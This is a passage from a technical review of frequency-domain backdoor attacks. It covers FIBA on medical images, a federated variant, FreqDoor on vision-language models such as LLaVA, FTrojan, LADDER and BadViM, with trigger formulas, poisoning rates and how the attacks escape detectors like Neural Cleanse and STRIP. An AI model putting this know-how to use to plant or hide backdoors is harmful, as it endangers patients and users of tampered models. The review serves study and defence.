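$$|F'(u,v)|=|F(u,v)|+\alpha\,B(u,v)\,\bigl(|T(u,v)|-|F(u,v)|\bigr)$$

The mixing ratio $\alpha$ sets how far each magnitude moves towards that of the trigger image. The mask $B$ is 1 for the coefficients to be changed and 0 for the rest. In FIBA, it selects a square of low frequencies, with $|u|\le\beta M$ and $|v|\le\beta N$. The program combines the new magnitudes with the original phases and applies the inverse DFT. Because both images are real and the square is symmetric, the new spectrum keeps its conjugate symmetry, so none of the trigger is lost, unlike in Tree-Ring, where part of the key was lost.

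In a 512 × 512 image with $\beta=0.1$, the square reaches 51 cycles in each direction and contains about 4% of the coefficients. Suppose that one of them has a magnitude of 160,000 and a phase of 30°, and that the same coefficient of the trigger image has a magnitude of 300,000 and a phase of 200°. With $\alpha=0.15$, the new magnitude is

$$160{,}000+0.15\times(300{,}000-160{,}000)=181{,}000$$

The phase is still 30°, and the 200° is not used. The height of the wave rises from 1.22 to 1.38 grey levels. If the trigger image's magnitude were 60,000 instead, the new magnitude would be 145,000 and the height would fall to 1.11 grey levels.

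The square also includes $F(0,0)$, so mixing shifts the average brightness. If the picture averages 120 and the trigger image 180, every pixel rises by 9 levels. This alone lowers the PSNR to 29 dB, although a viewer who has not seen the original might not notice the change. In a colour picture, the red, green and blue channels can shift by different amounts, which gives the picture a slight tint.

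The added waves have the same phases as the picture they are added to, as in O'Ruanaidh and Pun's watermark, so the pixel pattern differs from picture to picture and is hard to copy. But someone with two poisoned pictures and their originals could solve for $\alpha$ and the trigger image's magnitudes, apart from rounding errors.

### Why a network can respond to magnitude

In *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) combined the phases of a picture of a revolver with the magnitudes of a picture of a jigsaw puzzle. People could still see the revolver, but a convolutional network, the usual type of image classifier, labelled the picture a jigsaw puzzle. In other examples, swapping the magnitudes of two pictures also swapped the labels the network gave them. The researchers conclude that such networks rely too heavily on magnitude unless they are specially trained.

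The experiment supports the idea behind the attack, but it replaced every magnitude, whereas FIBA moves only 4% of them, each 15% of the way toward the other image's values. Such a small change would probably have little effect on a network that had not been trained on the poisoned images.

As a remedy, Chen, Peng and colleagues also propose giving training pictures the magnitudes of other pictures while keeping their own correct labels. Combining two versions of this method reduced the error rates of four networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 27–31% to 9–12%. The same training might weaken a magnitude trigger, because the network would see many pictures with borrowed magnitudes and correct labels. The researchers tested the method on corrupted images, unfamiliar images and adversarial examples, but not on backdoors.

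### FIBA and medical images

*FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack designed for medical images. Some medical systems label every pixel, for example as kidney or tumour. A patch or a distortion can change what is at a given pixel, so its label no longer fits. Feng and colleagues argued that a trigger that leaves the image's phases unchanged would avoid this. They considered the case of a hospital that gives patient data to an outside company for training, or trains a model jointly with other hospitals.

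They attacked three kinds of system:

- **Skin lesions.** A network classified 25,331 close-up skin images from the ISIC-2019 dataset into eight diagnoses. The backdoor made it diagnose actinic keratosis, a form of sun damage. The poisoning rate was 10%.
- **Kidney tumours.** A pair of networks outlined kidneys and tumours in CT scans of 210 cases from KiTS-19. The backdoor made them label tumour as healthy kidney. The poisoning rate was 30%.
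- **Endoscopy.** A network drew boxes around instruments and image artefacts in 2,147 video frames from EAD-2019. The backdoor made it label artefacts as instruments. The poisoning rate was 20%.

The trigger image was a photograph from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The mixing ratio was 0.20 for the CT scans and 0.15 for the other two tasks, with $\beta=0.1$ throughout. For the CT scans, the ASR is the share of tumour pixels the network labelled as kidney, and for endoscopy it is the share of artefact boxes labelled as instruments. WaNet, one of the comparison attacks, warps the image slightly.

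| Attack | Skin lesions | Kidney tumours | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.9% | 59.0% | 10.5% |
| Blended image | 99.9% | 67.6% | 16.3% |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| FIBA | 99.5% | 71.4% | 16.6% |

The backdoor hardly changed performance on clean images. Accuracy on skin lesions was 85.4% with the backdoor and 86.2% without it. The overlap between the predicted and true tumour areas (their intersection divided by their union) was 54.5% with the backdoor and 56.2% without it, but it fell to 21.0% on CT scans containing the trigger.

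The CT results support the argument against warping, which moves the edge of a tumour away from its label. They are weaker evidence for the advantage of keeping the phase. Blending neither replaces nor moves any part of the image, and its ASR was only 3.8 percentage points below FIBA's. Both attacks' results varied by more than that across the three data splits. In endoscopy the two attacks were practically equal, and both failed on five out of six artefacts.

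Feng and colleagues also found that the backdoor at first activated 83% of the time when they mixed in COCO photographs other than the trigger image, which in watermarking terms means that the detector accepted almost any key. To fix this, they mixed some training pictures with 1,000 other COCO photographs and kept the correct labels. False activations fell to 7.2% and clean accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.4%, while the ASR fell by only 0.36 percentage points. However, the attacker has to alter twice as many pictures. For the CT scans, this left only 40% of the training images unaltered, so the attacker would need to control most of the data or the training itself.

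Mixing strength mattered more for CT scans than for skin images. On skin images, a ratio of 0.05 was enough for an ASR of 94.9%. On CT scans, the ASR rose from 58.8% at a ratio of 0.1 to 78.2% at 0.4, but ratios above 0.2 produced abnormal shading. An attacker who avoids this visible shading therefore leaves more than a quarter of the tumour pixels correctly labelled.

FIBA did well against four defences:

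- Fine-Pruning removes neurons that clean images barely activate. Removing 40% of them cut the ASR of the BadNets patch to less than 10%, but FIBA's was still above 90% after the removal of 80%.
- Neural Cleanse raises an alarm when its anomaly index exceeds 2. The index was 1.26 for FIBA and 2.56 for the patch. The blended image and WaNet also escaped, with 1.68 and 1.89.
- STRIP overlays other pictures on the input and checks whether the output stays the same. FIBA and WaNet escaped it, but the patch and the blended image did not.
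- DF-TND looks for an unusually large rise in the score of one class. The rise was 6.7 for FIBA, 10.5 for WaNet and 60.4 for the patch.

None of these defences examines the Fourier magnitudes of the input, which is where the trigger is.

### The federated version

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server. The server never sees the training images, so it cannot inspect them for triggers. *Federated Learning Backdoor Attack Based on Frequency Domain Injection* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses the FIBA formula in this setting, with $\alpha=0.15$ and a larger square of $\beta=0.2$.

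There were 100 participants, and the server picked 10 in each round. A malicious participant trained on poisoned images and multiplied its update, usually by 10, so that averaging it with the honest participants' updates would not erase its effect. It also limited the size of its changes during training, because a server may reject or shrink unusually large updates.

On CIFAR-10, traffic signs and skin lesions, the ASR was above 99% in every condition, and clean accuracy was within about four percentage points of a model without a backdoor. A visible patch did about as well. When honest training continued after a single poisoned update, the magnitude backdoor lasted longer than a blended one but not as long as the patch.

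The trigger's PSNR was 30.0 dB on CIFAR-10 and 26.6 dB on skin images, higher than for the other two triggers. But on skin images it had the lowest SSIM, a measure of similarity in local brightness, contrast and structure that equals 1 for identical images. Its SSIM was 0.892, compared with 0.909 for the blended trigger and 0.987 for the patch. The Neural Cleanse index was 1.38, again below the alarm level. The backdoor also still worked after the server added a small amount of random noise to the model.

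### FreqDoor and models that describe pictures

A vision-language model takes a picture and a text prompt and replies in text. Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *FreqDoor*, mixed magnitudes to put a backdoor into three such models, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. The trigger is only in the picture. When it is present, the model inserts text chosen by the attacker into an otherwise normal reply.

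These models have an image encoder, a large language model, and a smaller module between them that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Prodhan and colleagues trained only this linking module, which takes much less computation than training the whole model. They minimised

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{clean}}+\mathcal L_{\text{poison}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{meaning}}$$

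The first term rewards the model for predicting each word of the target text for a clean image. The second does the same for a triggered image, whose target text includes the attacker's addition. The third, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards predictions close in meaning to the target words, so that the rest of the reply still describes the image.

The attack assumes full access to the model, and the training data was 60% clean and 40% poisoned. The attacker would therefore be a company or fine-tuning service that distributes a tampered model and does not have to worry about anyone inspecting the training images, so the trigger only has to go unnoticed when the model is in use.

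The ASR varied considerably between models and datasets:

| Task and dataset | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, Flickr8k | 99.6% | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| Captions, COCO | 89.3% | 83.6% | 54.5% |
| Questions, VQAv2 | 99.6% | 92.4% | 79.6% |
| Questions, OK-VQA | 98.1% | 85.9% | 89.6% |

Prodhan and colleagues attribute the lower attack success rate on COCO to its more varied pictures and captions. They trained the question-answering models on FS-VQA, a different dataset with full-sentence answers, so the backdoor carried over to new sets of questions.

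To check the rest of the reply, they removed the inserted text and scored what remained. On the two question sets, the score for triggered pictures was at most 2.1 percentage points lower than for clean ones. The drop was larger for captions. BLIP-2's BLEU score, which measures overlap with captions written by people, fell from 0.342 for clean pictures to 0.309 for triggered ones on Flickr8k, and from 0.306 to 0.235 on COCO. Each comparison uses the same backdoored model for both kinds of picture, so it does not show how much the training changed the model's captions for clean pictures.

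Visible triggers often worked better than FreqDoor. On BLIP-2, the only model used for this comparison, a BadNets patch had an ASR of 99.9% on Flickr8k and 99.2% on COCO, and a blended trigger reached 100% on both. The gap was largest on COCO, where FreqDoor reached 89.3%. The blended trigger ruined the rest of the Flickr8k captions, lowering the BLEU score from 0.326 to 0.078, but the patch did not. However, the model backdoored with the patch also produced the attacker's text for 32.8% of clean COCO pictures. Prodhan and colleagues list no such rate for FreqDoor. Feng and colleagues had found that a magnitude backdoor can respond to almost any mixed-in photograph, so tests with other trigger images would be useful too.

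### Compression, blur and detectors

Routine image processing weakened the FreqDoor trigger but did not always disable it. The table gives the ASR for captions after JPEG compression and after a Gaussian blur.

| Model and dataset | Unprocessed | JPEG | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, Flickr8k | 99.6% | 64.0% | 61.5% |
| BLIP-2, COCO | 89.3% | 55.9% | 57.6% |
| InstructBLIP, Flickr8k | 99.8% | 64.0% | 75.9% |
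| InstructBLIP, COCO | 83.6% | 59.1% | 75.4% |
| LLaVA, Flickr8k | 98.4% | 53.2% | 8.5% |
| LLaVA, COCO | 54.5% | 51.6% | 9.8% |

The attack is dangerous because it still succeeds on more than half of compressed pictures. But it does not remain effective on LLaVA after blurring, although Prodhan and colleagues claim that it withstands common processing in general. This is possibly because a Gaussian blur, like the trigger, changes magnitudes and leaves phases alone, so it alters the magnitudes that the backdoor has learned to recognise.

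They also tried three detectors, each set to a 5% false-alarm rate. The table gives each detector's AUC, followed by the share of triggered inputs it caught.

| Detector | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 0.583, 12.2% | 0.485, 4.4% | 0.463, 7.6% |
| Beatrix | 0.990, 57.6% | 0.810, 21.6% | 0.578, 5.0% |
| STRIP | 0.870, 60.0% | 0.842, 50.6% | 0.433, 34.4% |

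Prodhan and colleagues emphasise the first row and describe the attack as highly resistant to "spectral feature-based detection". Here "spectral" refers to the matrix calculation that Spectral Signatures uses to find outliers in the network's internal features, not to the frequencies of a picture. The method's failure to detect the attack therefore does not show whether the trigger is visible in the Fourier spectrum.

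The other two detectors did much better on BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. STRIP caught at least half of the triggered inputs on both. On LLaVA, it missed its target and wrongly flagged 53.1% of clean inputs, a higher rate than for triggered inputs.

The two Beatrix figures for BLIP-2 cannot both be right if they come from the same inputs. A detector that catches only 57.6% of triggered inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate can have an AUC of at most

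$$0.05\times0.576+0.95\times1=0.979$$

Even if the lower figure is correct, Beatrix detected more than ten times as many triggered inputs as random guessing would at the same false-alarm rate. So the trigger is hard to detect on LLaVA, but not on all three models.

### How visible the FreqDoor trigger is

Prodhan and colleagues call the trigger visually imperceptible. To see how its strength affects the attack, they varied the mixing ratio at test time without retraining the models:

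| Mixing ratio | PSNR | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 32.9 dB | 24.4% | 31.6% | 20.4% |
| 0.15 (default) | 27.7 dB | 89.6% | 84.4% | 46.8% |
| 0.25 | 24.1 dB | 99.2% | 94.0% | 55.2% |
| 0.35 | 21.4 dB | 99.2% | 92.0% | 54.0% |

At the default ratio, a typical pixel value changes by 10.5 levels out of 255, nearly five times as much as in the 512 × 512 watermark example. The PSNR is slightly lower than that of the blurred StegaStamp photographs in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The SSIM was about 0.90.

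These figures do not prove that people would notice the trigger, because PSNR can exaggerate how visible a smooth change in brightness or colour is. They do not support calling it imperceptible either, and that claim needs a test with viewers as well as the example pictures, PSNR and SSIM given as evidence. The fainter version, at 32.9 dB, activated the backdoor in less than a third of cases. A model trained on that version might do better, as Feng and colleagues' skin-lesion network did when they trained it at a ratio of 0.05.

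The same caution applies to a test of different frequencies, because the models again stayed fixed. The ASR was between 50% and 56% when the trigger was restricted to low frequencies, and 4% or less with only middle or high frequencies, although the PSNR then rose above 45 dB. This shows which frequencies the models had learned to use, not which ones they could learn. When Feng and colleagues trained a skin-lesion network with a high-frequency version of FIBA, the ASR was 98.4%. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WPDA*, criticise FIBA and similar attacks for choosing a fixed set of frequencies regardless of the dataset, which they say makes the attacks less effective.

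## Choosing which frequencies carry the trigger

FIBA changes the same square of low frequencies for every dataset and network. Other designers choose the frequencies more deliberately, but they disagree about where a trigger should go. As with watermarks, the frequencies people notice least tend not to survive JPEG compression, and the ones that survive are harder for a network to learn.

### Measuring sensitivity with a Fourier heat map

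A trained network does not respond equally to every wave. A Fourier heat map, which Yin, Lopes and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures the effect of each wave separately. Hammoud and Ghanem describe the procedure in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*. It uses a pattern $U_{u,v}$ that contains a single wave, so its only nonzero Fourier coefficients are at $(u,v)$ and the mirror position. The squares of its pixel values add up to 1. The program adds this pattern to a batch of test pictures:

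$$\tilde x=x+\alpha\,r\,U_{u,v}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength and $r$ is randomly +1 or −1. The program records the network's error rate on the altered pictures, plots it at $(u,v)$, and moves on to the next wave. A high value on the finished map means the network makes many mistakes when that wave is present.

Every wave has the same total energy, so the map compares frequencies at equal pixel error. In a 32 × 32 picture with pixel values from 0 to 1, setting $\alpha=1$ changes a typical pixel by 1/32, or about 8 grey levels. Because of conjugate symmetry, the 1,024 coefficients form 514 different waves, so the network has to classify the test pictures 514 times. For 224 × 224 pictures, it has to classify them 25,090 times.

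A heat map shows which frequencies disturb a network trained on clean pictures, but a new network might learn a trigger more easily at other frequencies. Testing this requires training backdoored networks.

### Why a network can learn a pattern that people miss

People cannot see a pattern whose contrast is below a certain threshold, and the threshold is high for very fine patterns. A network has no such threshold because it computes with the pixel values themselves. Consider a small filter in its first layer with the weights

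$$\begin{pmatrix}+1&-1\\-1&+1\end{pmatrix}$$

The filter gives zero wherever brightness is constant or changes at a steady rate. On a checkerboard that raises and lowers alternate pixels by $a$, it gives $+4a$ or $-4a$ at every position. Most image networks set negative values to zero, and averaging the remaining values over the whole picture, zeros included, gives $2a$. The filter therefore removes most of the picture, and the averaging adds up the trigger. Training strengthens such a filter because the checkerboard always comes with the same label.

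Texture also produces some response, but photographs have little energy at very high frequencies, so a trigger is easier to detect there. The 512 × 512 watermark was likewise easier to detect at 80 cycles than at 20.

Networks show the same tendency. *LADDER* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) added random patterns of equal strength to the low, middle or high frequencies of CIFAR-10 pictures. With the faintest patterns, the ASR was 86% for low frequencies, 99.96% for middle and 100% for high. The low-frequency pattern had to be four times as strong to reach 99%.

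### Overwriting the most sensitive coefficients

Hammoud and Ghanem considered an attacker who trains the network for the victim and knows its architecture. The attacker first trains a clean network, draws its heat map and selects the $k$ most sensitive frequencies. A mask $M$ is 1 at those frequencies and 0 elsewhere. For each colour channel $S$ of a poisoned picture, the program computes

$$S'=\mathcal F^{-1}\bigl(\mathcal F(S)\odot(1-M)+A\bigr)$$

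where $\mathcal F$ is the DFT and $A$ holds one fixed value at all the selected frequencies. This is the BadNets patch equation applied to a spectrum, since the program erases the original coefficients and stamps new values in their place.

The original coefficients vary from picture to picture, so replacing them changes the pixels differently each time. The new coefficients are the same in every poisoned picture, apart from rounding errors. This regularity may help the network learn the trigger even when the new values are not unusually large.

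The PSNR was about 47 dB on ImageNet and 43 dB on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, but the attack success rate depended heavily on the dataset and the poisoning rate. The table gives results for ResNet-18. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10, divided into 100 classes.

| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 60.6% | 71.1% | – |
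| 0.2% | 72.3% | 92.8% | 89.6% | – |
| 1% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 87.7% |
| 3% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.3% |

A poisoning rate of 0.1% means 50 poisoned pictures in each CIFAR dataset. They make up a much larger share of the target class in CIFAR-100, which has 500 training pictures per class, than in CIFAR-10, which has 5,000. That may explain why the attack worked on CIFAR-100 and failed on CIFAR-10.

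To test whether the heat map helped, Hammoud and Ghanem also tried random frequencies on ImageNet. At a 1% poisoning rate and nearly the same PSNR, two random selections gave ASRs of 54% and 57%, compared with 88% for the most sensitive frequencies. This is good evidence that the choice matters on ImageNet. Their comparison with the least sensitive frequencies is less clear. One version, with a PSNR of only 31 dB, had an ASR of 0.3% at a 1% poisoning rate and 93% at 2%. This jump suggests that the results may vary considerably between training runs.

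Backdoor training also changed the heat map. When the trigger used random frequencies, the new map had isolated sensitive spots at the trigger's positions. Sensitivity rose sharply when the trigger used the least sensitive frequencies, but the map changed only mildly when it used the most sensitive ones.

On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression reduced the ASR to almost zero at a setting that Hammoud and Ghanem describe as 20% compression. When the training set also contained compressed poisoned pictures, the ASR stayed above 80% beyond 25% compression, by which point clean accuracy had fallen by 10 percentage points. This version of the attack needed more poisoned pictures. At a 0.2% poisoning rate, its ASR on uncompressed pictures was only 18%, compared with 72% for the original.

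An attacker can also choose frequencies without a heat map, as Song and colleagues do using statistics of the dataset. They split the pictures into wavelet bands and, within each group of four, select the band whose average coefficient is furthest from zero. They leave out the lowest band because changes there are too visible. They report an ASR of 98.1% on CIFAR-10 with two poisoned pictures out of 50,000, while none of the attacks they compared with theirs reached 13%. Hammoud and Ghanem had an ASR of 1.5% with 25 times as many poisoned pictures, so a result this strong needs independent replication.

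### FTrojan: fine patterns in colour

*An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) presents FTrojan, an attack in which the attacker only has to supply some of the training data. The 2021 version, *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, contains fuller results.

FTrojan first separates each picture into one brightness channel, Y, and two colour channels, U and V. People are less sensitive to fine detail in colour than in brightness, so the trigger goes into U and V. The program divides these channels into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, applies the DCT, and adds a fixed amount $d$ to the coefficients at (15, 15) and (31, 31). It then inverts the DCT and converts the picture back to red, green and blue. With the usual scaling, adding $d$ to the coefficient at $(k_1,k_2)$ in a block of $N\times N$ pixels adds the pattern

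$$\frac{2d}{N}\cos\frac{\pi(2m+1)k_1}{2N}\cos\frac{\pi(2n+1)k_2}{2N}$$

For small pictures $d$ is 30, so each pattern changes a colour channel by at most 1.9 levels. The pattern at (31, 31) changes sign at almost every pixel, and the one at (15, 15) varies about half as fast. Wang and colleagues combined the two because high frequencies are harder to see, while lower ones should better survive filters that remove fine detail.

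With 5% of the training pictures poisoned, the ASR was above 99% on all five datasets. The PSNR on CIFAR-10 was 40.9 dB, almost the same as for the watermark in the 512 × 512 example. Wang and colleagues also tried putting the trigger at a single position:

| Position | ASR, traffic signs | ASR, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 44.7% | 70.9% |
| (8, 8) | 77.1% | 13.7% |
| (12, 12) | 96.7% | 90.4% |
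| (20, 20) | 95.2% | 99.7% |
| (28, 28) | 98.7% | 99.9% |

The low positions gave poor and erratic results, probably because the pictures' own coefficients vary widely there. At (8, 8) on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy also fell from 87.1% to 82.8%. If a network cannot recognise the trigger, the poisoned pictures are wrongly labelled examples that make training harder.

The benefit of the colour channels is less certain. Wang and colleagues concluded that adding the same amount to red, green and blue made the attack less effective and the pictures worse. The ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.97% to 95.99%, but the PSNR rose from 40.9 to 45.7 dB, which means the pictures changed less. Converting U and V back to red, green and blue enlarges the change, and a change in U roughly doubles in the blue channel. The colour trigger may therefore have worked better only because it was stronger. It may still be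 harder to see despite its lower PSNR, which counts errors in colour and brightness equally. A fair comparison would set both versions to the same strength.

A version with correct labels used $d=50$ and first altered the pictures to make the object harder for the network to recognise. The ASR on CIFAR-10 was 97.7% with both positions, 94.9% with (31, 31) alone and 53.3% with (15, 15) alone. The finer pattern was much easier to learn than the coarser one when the network could also use the object.

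In Liu, Qiao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, JPEG compression at quality 90 cut FTrojan's ASR from 99.8% to 9.4%, so including a middle frequency did not make the trigger robust to compression. JPEG exploits the same weakness in human vision as FTrojan. People hardly notice lost colour detail, so encoders usually store colour at half resolution and round it coarsely.

### Two kinds of low-frequency trigger

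*Stealthy Low-frequency Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a low-pass filter as the trigger. The filter keeps the DFT coefficients within a chosen radius and sets the rest to zero. Despite the title, the network has to recognise the absence of high frequencies rather than the presence of a low-frequency signal.

On CIFAR-10, the program kept a radius of 12 out of a possible 16, which removes about 56% of the coefficients. With 1% of the training pictures poisoned, the ASR was 97.1% and the PSNR was 32.9 dB. At first, pictures filtered at similar radii also activated the backdoor. Liu, Wang and colleagues fixed this by adding pictures filtered at nearby radii to the training set with their correct labels, much as Feng and colleagues had done with other COCO photographs. This lowered the ASR slightly.

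The trigger was not tested after compression or blur. Further blur would weaken the remaining coefficients near the edge of the circle, so the image might resemble one filtered at a smaller radius, which the corrected network has learned to ignore. Compression could also restore a little energy to the empty part of the spectrum.

LADDER adds a low-frequency signal. Its attacker supplies only data and does not know the victim's network. The trigger consists of three DCT coefficients per colour channel, and an evolutionary search chooses the position and strength of each. The search starts with ten random triggers and briefly trains a substitute network on each. It then scores each trigger on three goals: how well the substitute learns both the backdoor and the normal task, how small the change is, and how close the coefficients are to zero frequency.

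The search creates new candidates by exchanging parts between triggers and making random changes. A trigger beats another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The search keeps the unbeaten triggers, preferring those near a chosen target, and repeats the process 20 times. The attacker therefore does not have to decide in advance how much ASR to trade for invisibility.

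With 5% of the pictures poisoned, the ASR was above 99% on all five datasets, and the PSNR on CIFAR-10 was 44.8 dB. The search also works when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture. Liu, Qiao and colleagues tried 16 combinations of substitute and victim networks, including convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and the ASR was at least 99% in each. An attacker who can poison 5% of the data may therefore not need a heat map tailored to the victim's architecture.

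Leaving out one goal at a time gives an idea of the trade-off between robustness and keeping the change small. The average ASR on processed pictures fell from 82.5% to 24.9% without the goal of staying near zero frequency. It rose to 93.8% when the goal of keeping the change small was left out instead, but the change was eleven times as large and would have a PSNR of only about 24 dB.

### BadViM and Vision Mamba

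Vision Mamba models read a picture as a sequence of patches and keep a running summary called the hidden state. For patch $x_i$, the update is

$$h_i=\bar A_i\,h_{i-1}+\bar B_i\,x_i$$

The factor $\bar A_i$ determines how much of the earlier summary remains. If it is always 0.9, the effect of a trigger in a single patch falls to 0.5% after 50 more patches. A trigger that adds the same small amount in every patch accumulates to ten times that amount. *BadViM* (Wu and Zhang, 2025) therefore spreads the trigger over the whole picture.

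They also use a sensitivity map, but measure the average rise in the network's loss instead of its error rate. The loss depends on the network's confidence in the correct label, so it can change even when the predicted label does not. The attack puts random values at the most sensitive frequencies, adds the resulting pattern to the poisoned pictures and trains the network. It then recalculates the map and repeats the process. An extra term in the training objective pulls the hidden states of triggered pictures towards the average hidden state of the target class.

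On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the ASR was 99.9% for the small Vision Mamba model and 98.5% after JPEG compression of unspecified quality. These results do not show how much the choice of frequencies helped, because the attacker controls the whole training process and Wu and Zhang do not compare the sensitive frequencies with random ones or test the attack without the hidden-state term. The attack was just as effective on ResNet-18 (99.8% ASR), which has no running hidden state. Wu and Zhang also do not report PSNR.

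According to Wu and Zhang, the trigger survives because the sensitive frequencies are often low or middle, and JPEG preserves those. Hammoud and Ghanem's sensitive frequencies did not survive mild compression. The two studies used different architectures and training methods, and perhaps different JPEG settings, so both results may be correct.

### What each band offers

LADDER gives the clearest comparison because Liu, Qiao and colleagues ran the same search in different frequency bands of CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the ASR after JPEG compression at quality 90 and 50, and after a 3 × 3 Gaussian blur. The last column gives the ASR on unprocessed images for the faintest random patterns.

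| Band | Visibility at equal strength | After JPEG | After blur | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Probably highest | 89.9%, 79.8% | 95.2% | 86.1% |
| Middle | Lower | 9.7%, 9.1% | 11.8% | 99.96% |
| High | Lowest | 9.2%, 8.4% | 5.9% | 100% |

An ASR near 10% is about chance level for ten classes, so the middle and high triggers had practically stopped working. The brightness result casts some doubt on the tests. Raising the brightness by 10% multiplies every coefficient by 1.1, apart from clipping, and should barely affect a trigger. Yet the ASR of the middle-frequency trigger fell from 99.5% to 9.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 71.6%. The program may also have changed the pictures in some other way.

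The entries for visibility are the least certain. Wang and colleagues warn that low-frequency triggers become visible if they are too strong. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the middle-frequency and high-frequency triggers had the same PSNR, but the high-frequency one changed the features computed by an image-recognition network only half as much. Liu, Qiao and colleagues argue that low frequencies can hide more because pictures have much of their energy there. Neither group tested visibility with human viewers. Low frequencies can also suit attackers who smooth their triggers to escape detectors that inspect the spectrum.

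Low frequencies do not guarantee survival on every model. FreqDoor's trigger relies on them, but blurring almost disabled it on LLaVA.

### How far the watermarking argument applies

Liu, Qiao and colleagues support the use of low frequencies by citing Cox's argument for marking the significant parts of a picture. The LADDER results are consistent with that argument for ordinary compression and blur.

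Low-frequency triggers seem to conflict with the watermarkers' preference for middle frequencies, but much of the difference is in how the bands are named. Cedillo-Hernandez and colleagues put their middle-band mark at 80 cycles in a 512-pixel picture, or 0.16 cycles per pixel. In a 32-pixel picture this is 5 cycles, which corresponds to a DCT index of 10. LADDER's low band contains the lowest 18% of the coefficients. If that band is a square, it extends to about index 13 and so includes the watermarkers' middle band.

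The reason for avoiding the very lowest frequencies in watermarking also applies to backdoor triggers, because a network, like a blind watermark detector, has no cover image to subtract.

The analogy is weaker for heat maps, which Hammoud and Ghanem used to choose frequencies that a network is sensitive to. Compression can remove many of these frequencies without spoiling the picture for a viewer. They therefore lack the protection of the components Cox's group chose, which can't be removed without visible damage. A network can also learn from compressed examples and change what it responds to, whereas a conventional watermark detector always tests for the same pattern.

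### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

Most of these attacks have an ASR above 97%, but under widely different conditions. Song and colleagues poisoned two pictures, while Wu and Zhang poisoned 10% of the training set. FTrojan and LADDER require the attacker to control only some of the data, but BadViM requires control of the whole training process. Wang and colleagues found that poisoning 0.1% of the data gave a high ASR on CIFAR-10, but that traffic signs needed a higher rate. Hammoud and Ghanem found the reverse, with the 0.1% rate working fairly well on traffic signs and failing on CIFAR-10.

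Reproductions of the same attack also give different results. Both groups in the next table tested three earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the pictures poisoned. Each cell gives the ASR and the PSNR.

| Attack | Hammoud and Ghanem | Liu, Qiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 88.2%, 31.5 dB | 99.9%, 19.3 dB |
| FIBA | 95.1%, 19.4 dB | 97.6%, 29.7 dB |
| FTrojan | 99.1%, 41.0 dB | 99.8%, 41.2 dB |

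The groups used different networks, which could explain some of the difference in ASR. But PSNR depends only on the pictures, so a gap of 10 dB or more means the groups applied WaNet and FIBA with different settings or measured the change differently. Differences of one or two percentage points between attacks in separate papers therefore mean very little. A useful ranking would use the same network, poisoning rate and PSNR for every attack, and include poisoning rates low enough for some attacks to fail.

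## Detecting and removing frequency triggers

A defender who suspects a frequency trigger has no key, unlike a watermark owner, who already knows which pattern to look for. The defender's task is more like exposing someone else's watermark.

One simple method is to average the magnitude spectra of all pictures with the same label. Suppose the target class contains 5,000 clean pictures and 500 poisoned ones with the mark from the 512 × 512 example. One picture in eleven has the mark, so the average magnitude at each marked coefficient shifts by about 1,190. The standard error of the average is $20{,}000/\sqrt{5{,}500}$, or about 270, so the shift is 4.4 standard errors at each of 1,000 positions. However, the defender has to know what the average would have been without the mark, and a smooth change at low frequencies could be mistaken for an ordinary difference between classes.

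### A detector for DCT spectra

In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) compared the average DCT spectra of clean and triggered pictures. They studied eight triggers, including visible patches, a blended cartoon, faint optimised noise and faces altered by a generative network. All eight added energy at high frequencies, where photographs have little.

Triggers add high frequencies for different reasons. A small patch adds them through its sharp edges. Generative networks enlarge small grids of numbers into pictures, which leaves regular fine patterns. The blended cartoon probably adds them mainly through its sharp outlines. Zeng and colleagues instead attribute them to mixing two unrelated images, but this is doubtful for a weighted average. If two unrelated photographs have equal high-frequency energy, an 80 to 20 mix has only 68% as much as either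 one.

Their detector needs no examples of real triggers. They altered copies of clean pictures by adding a white rectangle, a coloured rectangle, random noise, a shadow or a faint second picture. They then trained a network to tell the DCTs of clean pictures from those of altered ones. The network needed six convolutional layers for pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, but only one linear layer for faces of 224 × 224 pixels, because larger pictures have many more high-frequency coefficients.

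The test triggers did not appear in the training set. Half of the test pictures were clean, so the false-alarm rates below follow from the published accuracy and detection rates.

| Dataset | BadNets patch | Blended cartoon | Other triggers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 96.3% | 99.6–100% | 2.3% |
| German traffic signs | 92.6% | 99.4% | 95.0–100% | 12.1% |
| Faces | 96.9% | 100% | 100% | 1.4%, or 12.1% in one test |

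The average detection rate was 98.5%. A similar detector that used pixels instead of DCT coefficients caught only 1.4% of the patches on CIFAR-10.

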